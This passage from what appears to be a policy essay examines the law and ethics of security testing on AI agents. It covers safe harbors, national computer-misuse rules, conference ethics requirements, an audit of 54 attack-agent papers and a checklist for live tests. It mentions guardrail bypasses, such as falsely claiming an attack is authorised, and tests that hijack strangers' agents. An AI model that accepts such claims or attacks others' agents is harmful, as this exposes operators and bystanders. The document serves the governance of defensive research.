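HackerOne (2026) turned much of this into standard terms in January. Companies that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive terms of service that would prevent it. They also agree to support a researcher if a third party makes a claim over the authorised work. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. The framework also covers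 AI safety and unintended behaviour, which the 2022 policy mostly leaves out.

The offer of support against third parties is the most useful part for agent testers, since it is the closest any of these policies comes to addressing tests that involve systems with different owners. But the framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a test spreads to a customer's mailbox, the company has not authorised that part of the test and had no power to.

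Supporters of legal protection have good evidence that the legal position is confusing, but less evidence of how much research it prevents, since studies that never began are hard to count. The comparison with ordinary computer security is still persuasive, because companies there received useful reports once they said what outsiders could test.

### Objections to a safe harbor

The British government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is only moderate evidence, because the representatives want reform and the countries' rules differ greatly. Still, the US policy has been in place for more than four years, long enough for an obvious loophole to appear.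 Conditions such as Portugal's would also be hard for a criminal to fake after an arrest, because someone who told neither the owner nor the authorities about a fault can't claim to have reported it immediately.

The risk to users is a more serious concern. The cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta unintentionally broke into outside companies, so good faith alone does not protect bystanders. A safe harbor should therefore waive the claims of the company that grants it but leave bystanders' claims intact, as HackerOne's framework does.

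Companies may also fear that testers will expose trade secrets, such as a model's hidden reasoning or an agent's standing instructions. The companies' own programmes suggest this risk is manageable. OpenAI pays for reports of models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning, and Microsoft does not regard extracting standing instructions as a vulnerability. A company can ask a tester to keep a secret out of her publication without forbidding the test. The case is harder when the secret is itself the problem, such as an instruction for a shopping agent to hide cheaper products. Letting the company veto publication in such a case would defeat the purpose of outside testing.

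Good faith is also hard to judge, especially when a security firm gains customers from its findings. IBM's definition requires that the tester act "solely" for good-faith purposes, but few commercial researchers have only one motive. HackerOne excludes extortion and suggests that companies and researchers settle disagreements by referring to common best practice. This works for ordinary software, where such practice is well established, but agent testers have not yet agreed on any.

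Conduct would be easier to judge than motive. A reviewer can check whether a tester used her own accounts, stopped when she saw a stranger's data, reported quickly and deleted what she had collected. The British plan relies on credentials instead, which Jen Ellis, a government adviser on cyber policy, says would "criminalise the individual, not the act". A careless accredited tester can do more damage than a careful student. The company whose agent was tested should not be the only judge, because the findings may embarrass it. A right to appeal to an outside body would therefore improve on leaving the decision to Anthropic's sole discretion.

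### Which tests the law protects

| Test setting | United States | United Kingdom | Portugal | Vendor policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy on the tester's own machines | Needs no computer-misuse protection | Same | Same | Terms still apply if the copy calls a vendor's model |
| Tester's own accounts on a production service | Federal charging policy only; lawsuits and state charges remain possible | Lawful with the owner's authorisation | Protected if she meets the decree's conditions | Protected by some vendors if the fault and method are in scope |
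| Live deployment built for the study | Lawful on her own agents; little protection if they enter other systems | Same, with no research defence | Same, unless the decree's conditions apply | Usually no special promise |
| Strangers' agents, without permission | Possibly no federal charges; otherwise unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain, because of the limits on deception and altered data | Unprotected |

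Only testing on an isolated copy is legally safe almost everywhere. Tests in the tester's own accounts have reasonable protection if the vendor has clearly authorised them. Someone who attacks a stranger's agent without permission faces at least one serious legal risk in all three countries. The Moltbook link campaign, for example, reached agents in more than 70 countries, and no researcher could have checked the law in each.

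### Lawful tests and ethical tests

A lawful test can still be unethical. For example, an operator with a legal right to share customers' data for security work might let a researcher attack its booking agent and see customers' passport details. The researcher might break no law, but the test would have worked just as well with invented passports. Staying within the scope of a bug bounty does not guarantee that a test is ethical either, because the scope records what a company will tolerate on its own systems, not what its customers would accept.

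An unlawful test can sometimes be justified. A British researcher might come across an exposed control panel like those O'Reilly found, and load one page to confirm it is real before she calls the owner. She may commit an offence, but she doesn't seem to have wronged anyone. The Menlo Report's principle of respect for law still gives her a reason to hesitate, because a legal rule also protects people whose circumstances she can't see. If she can already see enough from the address bar and login screen to warn the owner, she has no good reason to go further.

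## Ethics review, conference rules and what researchers report

Beyond the law, an ethics board may review academic researchers' live tests before they start, and a conference may reject the resulting paper. The main security conferences tightened their ethics rules in 2025 and 2026. The new rules have changed what researchers write about ethics, but there is little evidence yet of a change in how they conduct their research.

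### What an ethics board covers

A US ethics board has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one from outside the institution. It reviews the plan for a study and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The Common Rule, which governs these boards, applies to research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities extend similar review to all their research on people.

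Many agent tests fall outside ethics board review because they target a program rather than people, and a board that does review one can consider only some of the harm. The Common Rule tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds. A board can therefore ask whether a test might leak a customer's address, but it has little say over the risk that the published attack will help criminals. Happe and colleagues suggest giving some boards an explicit mandate to judge that risk before researchers publish.

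A security firm that funds its own tests usually has no legal duty to consult an ethics board, and an independent researcher has no institution to provide one. Either could pay a commercial board of the kind that reviews drug trials, but its members may not know what an agent with a mail tool can do. Some academics also lack access to a board. Hantke and colleagues, who interviewed 20 security researchers and analysed 99 calls for papers, were told that many countries have no such boards.

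### What six conferences required in 2026

Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the organisers have some power over them. IEEE S&P, for example, makes authors wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) has the most detailed ethics rules. Every paper needs an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. Unless authors can justify another method, they must list everyone the research or its publication could affect and describe the possible harms. They must then say which harms they reduced and which they didn't, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it.

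ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* follows the USENIX policy but requires an ethics appendix only if the paper raises potential ethical concerns. NDSS makes the section optional. The *Call for Papers* of IEEE Euro S&P and that of ACM ASIACCS each cover ethics in a short paragraph, so authors must guess what the reviewers want.

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Stakeholder analysis | Mitigations | Telling vendors about vulnerabilities | Papers that fail |
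|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required, or a justified alternative | Required, with a list of remaining harms | As soon as authors find them, unless they have convincing reasons to wait | Possible rejection without review |
| IEEE S&P | Required, but can say "None" | Not required | Required for sensitive data | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions | Possible rejection |
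| IEEE Euro S&P | Not required | Not required | Authors must address potential harms | No specific rule | Possible rejection |
| ACM CCS | Required if there are concerns | As at USENIX, if there are concerns | As at USENIX, if there are concerns | As at USENIX | Rejection without review if a required section is missing |
| NDSS | Optional | Not required | Authors must address potential harms | Report a serious vulnerability, or discuss a plan to | Possible rejection |
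| ACM ASIACCS | Not required | Not required | No specific rule | No specific rule | Possible rejection |

USENIX also gives guidance on testing live services without informed consent, which applies directly to agents. Authors should consider the burden on the service provider, including its staff's time, and the effects on ordinary users. They should look for other methods, even if those are harder, and keep the experiment small. They can't justify a procedure just by pointing out that an earlier paper used it. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, cause it anyway and then advise others on how to avoid it.

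At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, an ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag. According to Hantke and colleagues, one or two members typically question the authors and make a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. A paper can miss this check if its reviewers look only at the technical work. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

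USENIX first required an ethics section in every submission in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20 percent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. USENIX (2026) has made the appendix optional again for the 2027 conference, though it strongly encourages authors to include one. The strictest of the six rules therefore lasted two years, perhaps partly because people resented it. One programme chair told Hantke and colleagues that almost everyone hated the rule, mainly because of rejections over formalities.

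### What 54 papers on attack agents report

The most detailed evidence of what researchers report comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), an audit of 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026 about AI agents that break into computers. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of mainly peer-reviewed work, and 19 more among papers that cite two early studies. Each paper had to present an agent that selects and carries out attacks, and report a trial of it. They excluded benchmarks and chatbots that only give advice.

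Happe and Cito assessed each paper on eleven dimensions. Ten came from the Menlo Report's principles and the 2026 conference rules, and they added one about future models. For most dimensions, they recorded whether the paper addressed the matter explicitly, partly or not at all. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers using the same written rules, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

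| Dimension | Number of papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 had a separate section, 17 had scattered remarks, 17 had nothing |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 named two or more stakeholders, 24 named one |
| Weighing harms and benefits | 4 weighed them and stated a decision, 20 mentioned both, 30 did neither |
| Dual use (possible misuse by criminals) | 19 gave a concrete example, 12 mentioned it, 23 did not |
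| Effect of better future models | 2 considered added harm, 7 only the benefits, 45 neither |
| Protecting the experiment | 18 described two or more safeguards, 31 described one, 5 none |
| Ethics review | 1 mentioned an ethics screening, 9 reported none where it seemed relevant, 44 did not need it |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | 1 found some and told the vendors, 53 found none |
| Disclosure of guardrail bypasses | 9 used a bypass and reported no disclosure, 3 chose a model with weaker guardrails, 42 did neither |
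| Release of the agent | 21 published code, 6 published only attack prompts, 4 withheld or restricted it for security, 23 did not say |
| Advice for defenders | 4 gave advice specific to language models, 13 gave general advice, 37 gave none |

Thirty-one papers (57 percent) acknowledged that criminals could misuse the agent, but only eight (15 percent) reported a concrete measure against misuse. A measure counted as concrete if it was disclosure to the affected company, restricted access to the agent, or advice on defending specifically against language models. Forty-nine papers (91 percent) described protecting the experiment, for example by isolating the agent or having a person approve its commands. These safeguards do little for the public once the agent is available to download, because a criminal can remove them.

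The size of this gap depends on what counts as a measure. A third of the papers qualify if general security advice counts, and 38 papers qualify if withholding the code and prompts without giving a reason also counts. The second count is probably too generous, because researchers often keep code private for reasons unrelated to safety. Of the 31 papers that recognised the risk of misuse, 15 offered neither a concrete measure nor general advice.

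Nine papers (17 percent) describe bypassing a model's guardrails, the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, and none reports telling the model's provider. This practice goes back to the two early studies behind the citation search, one of which Happe and Cito wrote themselves. The provider could learn from a single email which wording works on its current model, even if the bypass was only a sentence claiming that the attack was authorised and the provider already knew that trick.

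#### How far the audit applies to live agent tests

The audit covers papers on agents that carry out attacks and leaves out tests that attack the agents themselves. This matters most for disclosure, because only one of the 54 papers found new vulnerabilities, while a test of someone's mail agent is meant to find faults in a product. The audit therefore can't show how often agent testers report the faults they find.

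Ethics review is also more relevant to live tests than to most of the papers in the audit. Of the nine papers that seemed to need it, four had only sent attacks over the public internet to a machine set up for testing. Happe and Cito included these four because an accident could affect somebody else, which is a sensible precaution after the accidental break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta. The need for review is much clearer when the test is on a stranger's agent, because it affects somebody even when nothing goes wrong.

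Happe and Cito judged only what researchers wrote in their papers. Some researchers may have contacted a provider without mentioning it, and others may have described a safeguard they used carelessly. Happe and Cito therefore treated a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as evidence of misconduct.

Most of the papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so they provide a baseline for measuring later changes but can't show whether the rules work. Only 37 percent had the separate ethics section that USENIX and IEEE S&P made compulsory, so most would not have met the new requirements.

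### Do the rules produce only paperwork?

Happe and Cito expect the gap between recognising misuse and preventing it to remain under the new rules. Authors can meet most of the requirements by describing stakeholders and harms. If the agent attacks only an isolated network using known methods, the rules on ethics review and disclosure usually don't apply. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complex password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords.

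But more than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, and one said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. The requirement can therefore prompt some authors to think, even if others copy. These self-reports are probably more favourable than average because they come from people who volunteered for a study of ethics.

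Interest in ethics was also growing before any of the four leading conferences required all authors to include an ethics section. Ethics-related terms were largely absent from their papers in the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3 percent of them by 2024. A requirement may still be needed, because an optional appendix is least likely to reach authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. One interviewee said the most troubling papers come from those authors.

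In the audit, seven of the 31 papers that recognised dual use reported a concrete measure to prevent misuse, compared with one of the other 23. This may mean that researchers who write about misuse also do more to prevent it. Happe and Cito report that the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), but a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. Even a real difference wouldn't show that writing an ethics section made anyone more careful, because careful researchers may do both.

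It is too early to say whether the rules reduce harm, but they seem more likely to improve disclosure than consent. IEEE S&P sets a deadline for telling vendors, and an author who forgot can still tell them while the paper is under review, but a researcher who has already steered a stranger's agent can no longer ask for permission first. The threat of rejection may deter other researchers, but only advance review can stop a particular test. Some junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult a conference's ethics committee earlier. Several senior researchers thought the committees lacked the time, and a previous advice service had closed for lack of interest.

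USENIX's change of policy could help test whether requiring the appendix affects what papers report. Researchers could apply the same scoring rules to papers from 2026, when the appendix was compulsory, and from 2027, when it is optional. They should compare how many papers report concrete measures, not how many have an ethics section. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15 and 30 percent, they would need about 120 papers from each year, so they would probably have to include other kinds of attack research to reach that number.

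### A checklist for live agent tests

Happe and Cito turn the conference rules and their own findings into a checklist for papers on attack agents. It asks authors to:

1. Include a separate, titled ethics section.
2. Identify several stakeholders and the effects on each.
3. Weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain why they continued the research and published it.
4. Reduce the harms, both during the experiment and after release, or list those that remain.
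5. Describe concrete ways in which criminals could misuse the work.
6. Consider how better models could change the analysis.
7. Consult an ethics board if the work involves people or other parties' systems, even with their consent, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet.
8. Report vulnerabilities to vendors and guardrail bypasses to model providers.
9. Tell defenders how to protect themselves.

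This list suits a tool that runs in a laboratory. In a live test, the tester also relies on someone else's agent and may leave things behind in systems she doesn't control, so her paper should cover six more items.

| Item to add | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| Permission | Who agreed to the test, what they agreed to, and who refused or never replied |
| Need for a live test | What a copy could not show, and how many live attempts the tester made |
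| Reach | Whose data the agent could read, and whom it could contact or charge |
| Stopping | Who could stop the agent, how quickly, and whether anyone had to |
| Notice to operators and bystanders | Whom the tester told, when, and how people could ask her to delete their data |
| Clean-up | What she planted or created, what she removed, what remains, and when she last checked |

Giving notice and cleaning up are the easiest steps to neglect because testers already have their results by then. Requiring testers to report the date of their last check would make it harder to write "we cleaned up afterwards" without having checked.

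For the shop chatbot discussed earlier, the entry could be short. The researcher might write that the owner agreed by email to 12 messages, that she sent nine from her own two accounts, and that the reply to the ninth revealed a stranger's order. She could add that she stopped there, told the shop within an hour, deleted her copy, and confirmed a week later that the shop had informed the customer. A reviewer could ask to see the emails and the log, which is a better check than asking whether she had considered the risks.

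Companies that pay for bug reports could also ask for the same six items before paying for a finding from a live test. This would cover many testers who never submit a paper, but not those who attack strangers' agents outside a bounty programme.
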